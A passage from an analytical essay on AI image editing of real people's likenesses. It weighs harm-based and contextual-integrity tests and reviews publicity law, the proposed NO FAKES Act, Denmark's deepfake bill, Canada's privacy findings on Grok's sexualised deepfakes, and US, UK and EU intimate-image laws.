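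How much harm the picture would do depends on what happens to it afterwards. Wu and colleagues identify several factors, including how much authority viewers attribute to the sender, how fast the image spreads, and what checks people make before acting on it. An employer who contacts the police will learn that there was no arrest, but one who stops giving Pettifer shifts without checking may never tell him why.

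The provider can also change the picture. If the board reads "Wanted for turning fifty", the party guests lose almost nothing and the picture is unlikely to fool an employer. The joke should be written on the board itself, since a label in the corner is easy to crop out. This is probably the best answer to F, and the provider can offer it without finding out what the requester intends.

### Pictures that nobody else sees

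The harm test works least well for Carl Öhman's secret deepfake, a video that nobody but its maker will ever know about. Every probability of harm in the formula is zero, so even a trivial benefit would justify making it.

A harm theorist can reply that no real picture is so secure. McGlynn and Toparlak (2024), in *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, argue that making a sexually explicit deepfake creates a file that people can share deliberately, by accident or through hacking. For example, Google's search results included sexual images from Grok's website that were not meant to be public, according to Heise's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok*. A provider can't guarantee secrecy, and that is enough reason for it to refuse. But the risk of a leak doesn't explain well why making the video is wrong, since it implies that the video would be acceptable if the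 maker's computer were secure enough.

Another reply is that making the image harms the woman because the man comes to see her as a sexual object. Kirkpatrick answers with a variation in which software picks a victim at random from public photos and the maker never learns who she is. She has still lost nothing that she could notice. A harm theorist could insist that using her likeness without permission is itself the harm, whatever the consequences. But then the harm test depends on whether she consented, so it is no longer a separate guide from the consent test.

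A better reply looks at the practice as a whole. If men are free to make such pictures, women who know this may stop posting photos or feel uneasy about the men they meet, even if they never discover a picture of themselves. That harm is real even if no picture leaks. But it depends on women knowing about the practice, so it would disappear if everyone kept the practice secret. This reply therefore won't satisfy people who feel that the man in Öhman's example has wronged this particular woman.

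### What the sums leave out

Some harms are too thinly spread to notice when weighing a single edit. Kirkpatrick cites the philosopher Regina Rini's idea that recordings act as "epistemic backstops", because people are less likely to lie when a recording could expose them. Every convincing fake may weaken this backstop a little. One realistic picture of a politician in a clown costume, as in D, makes no measurable difference, but a provider that counts the harm of each edit as zero will miss any harm that accumulates over a billion edits.

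A natural response is to count a share of the total harm against each edit, much as governments tax pollution. A provider might, for instance, require a label on every realistic edit, however innocent. This approach requires an estimate of the total harm, but some philosophers think warnings about lost trust are overstated, and Wu and colleagues found that public reporting can't show how often people misuse current image models.

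Benefits are even harder to count than harms. Harms come to light when victims complain, journalists investigate or states sue, but a grandchild who is happy with the animated portrait in E has no reason to tell anyone outside the family. The Grok episode shows why providers shouldn't use engagement as a measure of benefit. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

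Engagement also includes the enjoyment of people who make abusive pictures. A strict calculation would count the requester's pleasure in C as a benefit, even if it comes from humiliating the woman. To leave it out, as most people would, the harm theorist needs a rule for which pleasures count, and the formula doesn't include one.

Finally, people who write policies tend to refuse whatever they can most easily imagine going wrong. A fake mugshot ruining someone's life is much easier to picture than the slow effect of retouching thousands of staff portraits towards the same pale, slim face, so a provider may block F and never examine B. OpenAI has given a related worry, that imagined harms distract from everyday benefits, as a reason for loosening its image rules.

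Counting cases is the best way to weigh harm against benefit. The Delft data contained about 32 other image conversations for every confirmed case of abuse, so blocking all image requests to stop the abuse would have blocked far more conversations than necessary. Refusing only to sexualise real people would have had little effect on the other users. But researchers usually count what already alarms them, and there is no similar study of staff portraits.

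### Where contextual integrity gives a different answer

The two tests give different results for edits that break a norm without hurting anyone. Suppose the manager in B shares the employee's tidied headshot with a chat group of friends who are kind about it, and the employee never finds out. The expected harm is close to zero and the friends enjoy the picture, so the harm test allows the edit. Contextual integrity rules it out because the employee supplied the headshot for work.

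Harm-benefit weighing and contextual integrity can also disagree about identical edits. Removing a bystander from a wedding photo is ordinary, but news photographers generally may not do the same to a picture of a street protest, even when the missing person makes no difference to the story. A harm theorist can defend that ban by appealing to readers' trust in news pictures, but damage to that trust is diffuse and hard to measure. Contextual integrity can rule out the edit without estimating the damage, because readers expect a news photo to show who was there.

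Context can also reveal an injury that a general list of harms would miss. Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* gives the example of a picture that shows a woman without the hijab she normally wears. A provider that measures severity by how much skin is showing would see almost no harm in it. A provider applying contextual integrity would ask who may normally see her hair, and under her own norms the answer might include her sisters but not her colleagues. The harm test can also identify the injury, but only after someone has told the provider what the hijab means to her.

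The harm test is more useful for deciding which violations matter most. Under contextual integrity, sharing the headshot with friends and putting an acquaintance in swimwear both break the norms under which the requester got the photo. A provider with limited time and imperfect filters should put far more effort into stopping the swimwear edit because the consequences could be much worse for the woman.

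## Checking the rule against publicity law

Courts were deciding who controls a photographed face long before image models existed, and a provider can check its own rule against their decisions. The most relevant American doctrine is the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, image or other marks of identity and comes mainly from state law. It fits Request G best, where a shop wants an image of a famous actor holding its candle.

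### From flour posters to baseball cards

The law professor Michael Goodyear (2026), in *Kodak to Deepfakes*, traces the right of publicity to the portable Kodak camera of the late nineteenth century. Earlier cameras were unwieldy and belonged mostly to professionals, but with a Kodak an amateur could photograph a stranger in public, and newspapers could show the picture to millions. In 1890 the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis responded with an article proposing a legal right to privacy.

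In 1902, New York's highest court rejected a right to keep one's picture out of advertising. A flour company had put a portrait of Abigail Roberson, a teenager, on about 25,000 posters without asking her. She wasn't famous and the portrait was flattering, but she found the posters humiliating. The decision was so unpopular that the state legislature passed a law the next year against using a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent.

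A right to be left alone is of little use to a baseball player who wants to be paid to appear on a card. In *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps* (1953), two chewing-gum companies fought over the use of players' pictures. Haelan had bought exclusive permission to use them, but Topps argued that the players had only promised not to sue Haelan, which gave Haelan no claim against a rival. A federal appeals court disagreed. It held that people have a right in the publicity value of their photographs, separate from their right to privacy, and called it the "right of publicity". People can license this right exclusively, which makes likeness something close to property.

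The US Supreme Court has ruled on the right of publicity only once, in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977). A television station had broadcast all of Hugo Zacchini's fifteen-second human-cannonball act on its news programme. The Court held that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech did not protect the station from his claim, because people who could watch the entire act at home had less reason to pay to see it. Goodyear argues in *Dignity and Deepfakes* that the decision helped tie the right to economic interests at the expense of its original concern with dignity.

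### What a claimant must show

According to Goodyear, a claimant must generally show that the defendant used their identity without consent and for the defendant's advantage, and that this caused an injury. States differ on the details. New York's law for living people covers only advertising and trade. Pennsylvania's statute protects people whose name or likeness has commercial value. California's statute covers products and advertising, but its courts also recognise a broader claim that doesn't require the defendant's advantage to be commercial.

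Identity can be broader than a face, so a face-recognition filter can miss uses of it that publicity law may cover. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), Vanna White, the hostess of the television show *Wheel of Fortune*, sued Samsung over an advertisement for its video recorders. It showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside a game board like the one on the show. A federal appeals court found that the robot wasn't her "likeness" under California's statute, but it allowed her broader claim because viewers would know whom the advertisement meant.

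California's Supreme Court limited the right of publicity in *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001). Gary Saderup had sold T-shirts and prints of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, a comedy act, without permission from the company that owned the rights. The court asked whether he had added enough creative content to transform the likeness into something more than an imitation. Free speech protects a work if the celebrity's likeness is raw material for it rather than its "very sum and substance." In close cases, a court can also ask whether the work sells mainly because of the celebrity's fame. Saderup lost because his drawing, though skilled, was a conventional portrait.

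### The candle and the clown

The shop in G would be using the actor's identity to sell a product. Unless she has signed a contract, it would do so without her consent, and she would lose the fee she could have charged. Altering her face slightly wouldn't help if her dress and the premiere still showed who she was, as *White* established. The *Comedy III* test wouldn't help the shop either, because the court designed it for expressive works and the candle picture is a plain advertisement. The shop needs her permission even if the picture is flattering.

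As far as the provider knows, nobody is selling anything in Request D, the clown costume. Mocking a head of government is political speech, which the First Amendment protects especially strongly. If the requester later sold the picture on T-shirts, the *Comedy III* test would become relevant, and the costume would probably count as a comment on the man. That is less certain than for a cartoon, because a realistic image model preserves the likeness as faithfully as Saderup did, and a judge might see a conventional portrait with a costume added.

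The results could change if each picture were put to the other's use. A shop that used the clown picture to sell candles might owe the politician money, while a satirist who gave the actor an absurd candle to ridicule celebrity endorsements would have a good defence. In contextual integrity's terms, publicity law applies to the release of a picture, and the transmission principle that matters most is sale. In G, the request happens to include the words "our candle", which suggest a commercial use. If the requester had typed "a candle", the provider would have had to guess how the picture would be used.

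### Who inherits a face

Claims for invasion of privacy usually end when the person dies, but property can pass to heirs. Courts and legislatures made it easier to extend the right of publicity beyond death by treating a person's likeness more as property. California protects a person's likeness for 70 years after death, and Indiana for 100. New York's right lasts 40 years and covers only people who lived in the state when they died and who died after the law took effect in May 2021. In Tennessee the right lasts ten years after death, then continues for as long as the heirs keep using the likeness commercially.

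These laws do little to protect the grandmother in Request E. California, for instance, protects a dead person's likeness only if it had commercial value when they died or gained it because of their death. The grandmother's other relatives would have no publicity claim there if one grandchild animated her portrait.

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), the proposed federal law on digital replicas, would drop the requirement of commercial value. Heirs would control realistic computer-generated depictions of the dead person for ten years after the death. They could extend this control five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, by showing that they had recently authorised public uses of the likeness, which few ordinary families could do. The heirs of somebody who died more than ten years before the law's passage would have to show recent public use to obtain any right.

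If the grandmother died last year, the bill would therefore let a relative object to the animation, but only if the grandchild made it public. That relative would be whoever inherited the right, through her will or, if she left none, under the ordinary inheritance rules. This identifies who has authority more clearly than the consent test could. But the heir might be a nephew who hardly knew her, and inheritance rules don't show what she would have wanted.

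### Laws written for digital replicas

Several legislatures have responded to AI with laws about digital replicas. The NO FAKES bill defines these as highly realistic, computer-generated representations of a readily identifiable person. The person must either not have appeared in the original, or have appeared in it before someone materially altered its "fundamental character". The mugshot in F and the swimwear picture in C would probably qualify. The tidied headshot in B wouldn't, and the wedding photo in A would contain no replica of the man the couple removed.

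| Law | Status | Whose likeness | Who may be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | Anyone's | Advertisers, people who knowingly publish an unauthorised likeness, and makers of tools whose primary purpose is producing one |
| California's AB 1836 | In force since January 2025 | Dead people with commercial value | Anyone who produces or distributes a replica in a film, video or sound recording |
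| New York's section 50-f | In force since May 2021, amended in December 2025 | Dead performers and personalities | People who use the replica or likeness without the heirs' consent |
| NO FAKES Act | Awaiting a Senate vote | Anyone's, with limits after death | People who publish a replica, platforms that ignore notices, and makers of tools built for the purpose |
| Denmark's bill | Introduced in October 2026 | Anyone's | People who share a replica, with removal duties for platforms |

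California and New York also regulate contracts for replicas of living performers. A term that lets a studio replace a performer's work with a replica is unenforceable if the contract lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer.

The version of the federal NO FAKES Act introduced on 20 May was the fourth in roughly three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes Passes* (2026). Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported that Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September.

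If the bill passed, state laws on digital replicas that existed on 2 January 2025 would remain in force. These include Tennessee's act and California's, which took effect on 1 January 2025. The bill would override many later state claims over replicas in expressive works, but not those that specifically concern elections or sexually explicit conduct.

### User, platform or toolmaker

Under the NO FAKES bill, someone who publishes a replica would be liable only if they knew that the person hadn't authorised it, or deliberately avoided finding out. An individual would owe at least $5,000 for each work, but could avoid liability by promptly removing the picture after learning of the violation. Pettifer could sue a neighbour who posted the mugshot publicly, and wouldn't have to prove that his own face had market value. But the bill covers making a replica available to the public, so it probably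 wouldn't apply to a mugshot sent privately to his employer, which could harm him more.

After receiving a valid notice, a platform such as a social network would have to remove a replica and any later uploads of the same file. A platform that made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. Files are matched by a digital fingerprint unique to each one, so an abuser could generate a slightly different picture that would require a new notice.

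Makers of general-purpose tools would face little risk of liability under the U.S. Senate text. It would hold a toolmaker liable if its product was primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people, had little other commercial use, or was marketed for that purpose. Otherwise the maker would not be responsible for what users published. ChatGPT and Gemini also edit photos of landscapes, pets and consenting customers, so their makers would almost certainly be protected. Meta's Muse Image feature might have been a harder case, because it had users name a particular person.

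The law would therefore leave most of the decision to the provider. The shop in G could owe the actor money even though the company that made the picture owed her nothing. A provider might still refuse, to spare its customers a lawsuit or because it thinks the use is wrong, but it would rarely have to refuse to avoid its own liability under this bill.

The bill has exceptions for news, documentary and biographical work, commentary, satire and parody, and fleeting uses. None of them applies to a replica that depicts sexually explicit conduct. The documentary exception also does not apply if the picture gives the false impression that the person really took part.

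An AI label is no defence under the bill, so the bill is closer to the consent test than to the harm test. Writing "Wanted for turning fifty" on the board removes most of the mugshot's harm, but posting the picture without Pettifer's permission could still be unlawful. The birthday joke might qualify as parody, though a lawyer would have to argue about whom it mocks.

### Denmark's right for everyone

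Denmark's proposed law would protect the person depicted even if their likeness has no commercial value. It covers lifelike digital imitations of anyone's appearance or voice, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026). B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reported that somebody had turned a picture of the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, into a video without her consent. Her bill would require technology companies to remove unlawful deepfakes quickly.

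Danish parties agreed on the idea in June 2025, and the government introduced the bill on 8 October 2026, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Parliament still had to approve the bill at that point, and Stampe hoped it would take effect at the turn of the year.

The bill targets sharing, as Politiken's *Kulturminister vil forbyde deling af deepfakes* (2026) shows. It would therefore help the woman in C if her acquaintance posted the swimwear picture, but apparently not if he kept it to himself. It would also help Pettifer, who would not need to show that the neighbour had made money from his face.

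Euronews describes an exception for satire, parody and political or social criticism, which would not protect misinformation that poses serious dangers to others. The exception should protect the clown picture in D, but it would not protect a realistic picture of the same politician declaring war, even if its maker called it a joke. This is a sensible distinction because it depends on what viewers might do if they believed the picture.

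### Why the neighbour has the weaker claim

Traditional publicity law protects the actor in G much better than it protects Alan Pettifer. If a neighbour fakes his mugshot out of spite, Pettifer may be able to sue for defamation, but in many states his publicity claim would fail because the neighbour did not use the image commercially. The woman in C has the same difficulty, although other laws deal with intimate images. The employee in B could object if the firm used the portrait in advertising without permission, but publicity law barely addresses whether the retouching lightened their skin.

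Goodyear wants courts to treat the right of publicity as a protection of dignity as well as income. He gives the example of an educator in Baltimore who received death threats and nearly lost their job after somebody faked a recording of them shouting racist slurs. The educator's voice had no obvious market price, and compensation for lost licence fees would not have addressed the injury. A commercial requirement effectively reserves protection for the rich and famous, although anyone can now be convincingly faked.

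Goodyear would therefore replace commercial use with the broader idea of advantage, as California's courts have done. Someone who fakes a picture of a particular person usually gains something from choosing that person, whether money, revenge or sexual pleasure. On this reading, the neighbour who wants to see Pettifer humiliated has gained an advantage from his likeness.

The history partly supports him. Roberson was an unknown teenager who complained of humiliation, so the right did not begin as a privilege of celebrities. Concern for dignity was a reason to create it, but New York's legislature responded to her case by restricting only uses of a person's likeness in advertising and trade.

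Goodyear's second argument concerns platforms. Section 230, a federal law, shields them from most claims over what their users post, including defamation. It makes an exception for intellectual property, so a platform could be liable for a user's deepfake if the right of publicity counts as intellectual property. Courts disagree on whether it does. As Goodyear explains, one federal appeals court held in 2007 that the exception covers only federal intellectual property, which leaves out state publicity rights, while another allowed a publicity claim against Facebook in 2021. The NO FAKES bill would settle the question for the new right it would create by classifying that right as intellectual property under Section 230.

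Treating the right of publicity as intellectual property makes a face an asset that people can license and bequeath, which is in tension with the dignity view that a face is part of the person. Goodyear describes his use of the property label as pragmatic, since it gives victims a way to make platforms respond without new legislation. That is a fair reason for a lawyer to use the label, but it doesn't help a provider work out why a private person's likeness deserves protection.

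### What a wider right could do to satire

Goodyear's change would remove a limit that also protects speech. A commercial requirement keeps most gossip, journalism and political mockery outside the right of publicity. If revenge and amusement count as advantages, almost everyone who uses another person's likeness gains one, including the satirist in D. Satirists would then have to rely on the exceptions.

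Judges saw this danger before AI. When the appeals court declined to rehear *White*, Judge Alex Kozinski wrote in dissent that too much protection for intellectual property does as much harm as too little, because later artists need to draw on the culture around them. Samsung's robot was a joke about a television show, and parody becomes risky if merely reminding the public of a celebrity can be unlawful.

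Goodyear replies that courts already balance publicity claims against free speech, as in *Comedy III*. This does protect speech, but mostly for people who can afford to go to court. Trendacosta (2026), writing for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, objects more broadly in *Tell Congress* that the NO FAKES bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the privacy harms of AI replicas.

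The bill's details lend some support to that worry. Suppose a head of government sends a social network a notice about the clown picture. If the network keeps the picture up and a court later finds that it wasn't satire, the network could owe thousands of dollars. Removing the picture carries no comparable penalty, so removal is the safer choice. The bill limits a platform's liability to actual damages if it reasonably believed a picture wasn't a digital replica, but that clause doesn't mention a reasonable belief that the picture was satire.

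The person who posted the picture could object, but would need to provide contact details and a notarized signature. The politician could also ask a court clerk to order the platform to identify the poster. Both steps would discourage an anonymous satirist, particularly one who worked for the government.

Under the bill, anyone who knowingly misrepresents a picture in a notice would owe at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exceptions in good faith would count as a knowing misrepresentation. This penalty might deter a politician from complaining about an obvious joke, but it would be less effective in doubtful cases, where the politician could sincerely believe that the picture wasn't satire.

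Providers could make the same mistake as an overcautious platform, and satirists would have even less recourse. The First Amendment restrains governments, so it doesn't require a private company to draw a politician as a clown. A company that refused every unauthorised likeness would easily comply with publicity law, but it would block political jokes that the law deliberately permits.

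## Checking the rule against privacy and intimate-image law

Privacy law can protect people whose faces have no market value, and it can bind the company that runs an image model as well as the person who posts the picture. The most detailed example is the investigation by Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, into the sexualised pictures that Grok made in the winter of 2025–26. His findings of 11 June 2026, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026), apply versions of all three tests to one image editor. PIPEDA is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, Canada's federal privacy law for businesses.

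The investigation covered xAI and its sister company X Corp., which runs X. The Commissioner found that they did not have valid consent to use people's images for sexualised deepfakes, and that a reasonable person would not consider that use appropriate. He looked only at sexualised deepfakes because their risks are so serious, so the findings don't cover whether a provider may edit a photo to remove a wedding guest or dress a politician as a clown.

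### An invented body is still personal information

PIPEDA defines personal information as "information about an identifiable individual". The Commissioner decided that a deepfake is the depicted person's personal information because it appears to be about them, even if what it shows is false, as when a model makes up the body in a fake nude.

In *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, Keren-Paz (2025) uses an analogy from genetics to defend the same conclusion in English law. If a gene is private, every version of it is private too. Likewise, if a woman's naked body is private, so is every picture of it, accurate or not. Keren-Paz also makes the practical argument that if privacy law covered only true information, victims would have to discuss in court whether the information was true. A gay teenager from a conservative religious family, for instance, might have to argue about his sexuality in front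 of the people he most wanted to keep it from.

The gene analogy works only for topics that are already private. It fits a sexual picture better than the mugshot in Request F, because arrests are often public. The Canadian definition has no such limit and would cover the mugshot, which shows an identifiable man and includes his name.

Keren-Paz would not make people liable for creating a sexual fake purely for their own use, though he sees a strong case for liability if the person depicted finds out. Kirkpatrick thinks the picture wrongs that person even if she never learns of it. PIPEDA partly avoids this dispute because it applies to the company. Even if a user never shows anyone the picture, xAI has processed a woman's photo to make it.

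### What people expect when they post a holiday photo

Under PIPEDA, a business normally needs a person's knowledge and consent to use their information, but the consent can sometimes be implied. The Commissioner's guidelines generally require express consent if any one of three conditions applies:

- the information is sensitive;
- the use is outside the person's reasonable expectations;
- the use leaves a meaningful risk of significant harm.

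He found that sexualised deepfakes met all three. They show people in sexually explicit situations and can lead to blackmail, psychological harm or job loss.

The Commissioner's reasoning about expectations is close to contextual integrity. People mostly post ordinary photos for unrelated purposes, such as showing friends and family a holiday or presenting themselves to employers. They don't expect a stranger to turn those photos into sexual images and spread them. In some cases, someone else posted the photo. The Commissioner therefore judged the new use by the setting the photo came from, and didn't treat its public availability as permission to sexualise it.

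In contextual integrity, a departure from expectations starts an evaluation, which may show that the new practice is justified even without consent. Under the Commissioner's PIPEDA guidelines, however, the departure is itself a reason to require express consent.

That difference doesn't matter for sexual images, but it would matter a lot if a provider extended the rule to all edits. No head of government expects a stranger to put him in a clown costume, so a literal reading would give him a veto over Request D. The stranger in Request A would hardly be surprised that a couple had removed him from their wedding photo. His face isn't especially sensitive information in that setting and the edit does him no harm, so implied consent would probably be enough.

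### Whether the user or the company is responsible

X Corp. and xAI had no process for getting consent from the people in the pictures. They argued that they didn't need one, because users bore "primary responsibility" for what they generated. X Corp. said that the user who instructs Grok initiates and determines any use of personal information. Both companies also argued that PIPEDA did not require them to get consent, because people used the tools for "personal" and "artistic" purposes.

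The Commissioner replied that PIPEDA applies to organisations that handle personal information in the course of commercial activity, as both companies did. Under their privacy policies, they collected what users posted or uploaded. Users supplied the photos and prompts, but the companies had developed the tool, hosted it and made it available as part of their business, so the companies' use was not private even if a user's purpose was.

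This reply applies to most online image editors. The acquaintance in Request C may want the swimwear picture only for himself, but the provider still processes the woman's photo as a business. The provider therefore has duties from the moment of the upload, whether or not a release follows. The lawyer Jasmine Samra concludes more broadly that developers may remain accountable for foreseeable misuse of their systems.

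The Commissioner's reasoning would not make every toolmaker responsible for its customers, because a paintbrush maker, for example, never receives the photo. A company whose software runs entirely on the buyer's computer doesn't receive it either, so the reasoning is weaker in that case, even though such software can do just as much damage.

### Four factors for an appropriate purpose

Even with consent, PIPEDA lets a business use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances. The Commissioner assessed whether a purpose was appropriate using four factors from an earlier court case, *Turner v. Telus Communications*.

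| Factor | What the Commissioner found |
|---|---|
| How sensitive the information is | Sexualised deepfakes contain sensitive information |
| Whether the business has a legitimate need | It has one for an image editor, but not for an editor that makes non-consensual sexualised deepfakes |
| Whether a less invasive method would work as well at a similar cost | The companies could have built in strong safeguards before launch |
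| Whether the loss of privacy is proportionate to the benefit | The harm to the people depicted far outweighs the benefit to the companies |

The last two factors resemble the harm test. But the Commissioner mainly weighed people's loss of privacy against the benefits to the companies, while the harm test also counts what the requester gains. That difference matters little in this case, since few people would give much weight to the enjoyment someone gets from undressing a stranger in a photo. It would matter for Request E, where the grandchild is the main person who benefits from animating the portrait.

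The third factor covers a case that the harm test can easily miss. A provider may conclude that an image editor does more good than harm overall and still be at fault, because it could have prevented most of the harm while keeping nearly all the good.

Both companies had done some of the necessary planning by carrying out privacy impact assessments, which try to identify a product's privacy risks. X Corp. had assessed Grok's older image model, Aurora, but did not add its successor, Grok Imagine, to the assessment until March 2026, months after the scandal. xAI had considered sexual exploitation and blackmail, but rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk and did not consider that large numbers of users might make them.

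xAI also hadn't assessed the public @Grok account separately from its private app. It argued that the account involved no new data processing, because it merely gave people another way to generate pictures and post them. The Commissioner accepted the technical point but still wanted a separate assessment, because @Grok showed its pictures to everyone who could read the thread. This is the most distinctively contextual step in the findings. The photo, the edit and the person depicted could all be the same in both products, but the recipients were different, and that was enough to change the privacy risk.

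In other respects, the findings differ from a contextual integrity analysis. The Commissioner discussed harm to individuals but did not ask, as Nissenbaum would, whether the new practice undermines the purposes for which people share photos online.

He also recognised that verifying consent might be impractical for a general-purpose chatbot or social network, and that some people might agree to a sexualised deepfake of themselves. But the companies had chosen to build and release their product this way, so they could not use the difficulty as an excuse. If they couldn't verify consent, they had to prevent the pictures. In practice, requiring consent therefore meant refusing a whole category of edits, including some that the depicted person would have welcomed.

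### What the companies refused and promised

X Corp. said it started its crisis protocol on 28 December 2025, but the companies took more than ten days to introduce their main technical restrictions. In March, X Corp. told the Commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. He was unimpressed because X Corp. hadn't said how many violations there were to begin with. xAI gave no figures to show that its measures had worked on the separate Grok app and website.

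He made five recommendations:

- suspend Grok Imagine on all products until the companies could show that their safeguards were sufficient;
- within six months, set up a formal process for anticipating other privacy problems with image tools and new products;
- provide an annual audit by an independent third party;
- within six months, document regular monitoring for sexualised deepfakes that get past the safeguards;
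- within three months, report progress on user warnings, complaint handling and risk assessments.

The companies disagreed with the Commissioner's conclusions and refused to suspend Grok Imagine, saying that new safeguards made suspension unnecessary. For example, xAI had improved its detection of requests to alter clothing and was testing a system that would take more account of a prompt's context. The companies agreed to the other four recommendations and also promised quarterly reports with statistics. The Commissioner declared the complaints well-founded but not resolved, because the companies hadn't shown that the new safeguards worked.

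The Privacy Commissioner couldn't force the companies to do more, because current law gives him no power to issue orders (*Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes*, 2026). He has asked for that power and for the power to impose fines. His second recommendation to the companies may be the most useful for ordinary photo editing, because it extends beyond sexual images and could lead them to consider cases like Pettifer's mugshot.

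### Laws on intimate images

Other laws regulate intimate images more directly, and they differ in whether they target the person who makes the picture, the person who publishes it, the platform that hosts it or the company that supplies the tool.

| Law | What it restricts | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing real or fake intimate images without consent | Individuals, and platforms that host users' content | Signed in May 2025; removal duty enforced since 19 May 2026 |
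| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult without consent | Individuals | Offences in force since February 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Failing to assess and reduce a platform's systemic risks | Very large platforms and search engines | Investigation of X over Grok still open in December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | AI systems that make sexual images of people without explicit consent | Providers and professional users | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
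| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Unmarked AI-generated or altered content | Providers and professional users | Applies since 2 August 2026, with extra time for marking by older systems |

The American TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image, real or synthetic, without consent (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). Platforms must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing this duty a year after the president signed the law. The next day, it sent warnings to a dozen companies that offered "nudify" tools, which turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes. The agency threatened civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation but said it had not formally decided that anyone had broken the law (FTC, 2026). Federal prosecutors in New York also announced two arrests (Orrick, *Nonconsensual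 Intimate Images Online*, 2026).

The act's removal duty covers images that appear on a platform, so an image provider that only returns a file to the requester may have nothing to remove. An image counts as intimate under the act only if it shows nudity or sexual conduct, which an ordinary swimwear picture does not. The act would therefore probably not help the woman in C, even if her acquaintance posted the picture.

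Britain goes further by targeting creation. Keren-Paz noted in 2025 that English law did not yet punish people for making sexual deepfakes of adults, although the government planned to change this. The new offences took effect in February 2026, after the Grok scandal, and cover both making such images and asking for them. In December 2025 ministers also announced a ban on nudification tools, which would apply to suppliers. In January 2026 the communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X over Grok under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. In May Ofcom said it would update its codes of practice, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Three Jurisdictions, Two Weeks* (2026).

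A 2024 directive also requires EU countries to criminalize sharing intimate or manipulated material without consent (Rigotti et al., 2025, *Overlapping offences, divergent logics*). Like the American act, this part of the directive concerns sharing.

### European action against X

The European Commission opened its own investigation of X over Grok in January 2026. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must identify the systemic risks of their services and reduce them. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. The Commission had not announced a decision by 3 December.

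The Commission has already fined X €120 million under the same law for deceptive blue checkmarks, following a two-year investigation (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). X is challenging the fine in court with the US government's support, which suggests that any penalty over Grok could take years to settle.

Data-protection law may add another duty. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advises in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that a platform which identifies systemic risks will probably have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, similar to the assessments that X Corp. and xAI got wrong. But the advice is of little use if a platform leaves its image editor out of its list of risks.

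The Digital Services Act also does not cover many image tools. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* notes that the Act can apply to Grok, which is built into a large platform, but not to a standalone nudify app. Michael McNamara, one of the lawmakers who led the European Parliament's work on the issue, told Euronews (2026) that people saw a gap in the law on deepfakes and wanted to fill it. In July 2026 the EU added a ban to its AI Act.

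### The AI Act's ban and its limits

The AI Act ban covers realistic AI images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of the person engaged in "sexually explicit activities", without their explicit consent. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, a provider breaks the ban by offering a system intended to make these images, or one that lacks adequate safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly makes them without significant technical changes. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a large company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

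A general-purpose editor can therefore comply even if a determined user occasionally gets past its filters, as long as the filters are good and the provider corrects the misuse it learns about. This resembles the Commissioner's view that companies must plan for foreseeable abuse. But the European ban is closer to the consent test, because explicit consent makes the image lawful and the provider doesn't have to weigh harms and benefits.

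Like the American act, the ban may not cover C. A normal swimsuit hides the intimate parts and a woman standing in one isn't engaged in sexually explicit activity, though a transparent swimsuit or a sexual pose could change that. Many of the pictures that caused the Grok scandal showed people in bikinis, so a provider that refused only what the ban clearly covers could still produce many such pictures. The Canadian findings use less narrow wording, but they don't define exactly when a revealing picture becomes a sexualised one.

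The AI Act also exempts personal, non-professional activity from its duties for people who use AI systems, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The acquaintance in C would have to worry about criminal law instead. Developers who release a model under an open-source licence are still subject to the ban.

Article 50 is concerned more with deception than with sexual images. Providers must put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated or altered images, unless the system only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially change the original. Greying the background of the headshot in B would probably count as standard editing, but the clown costume and the mugshot would need a mark. An employer looking at the mugshot wouldn't see that mark unless software displayed it. The act also requires professional users to tell viewers about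 deepfakes, but this doesn't apply to a neighbour acting out of spite.

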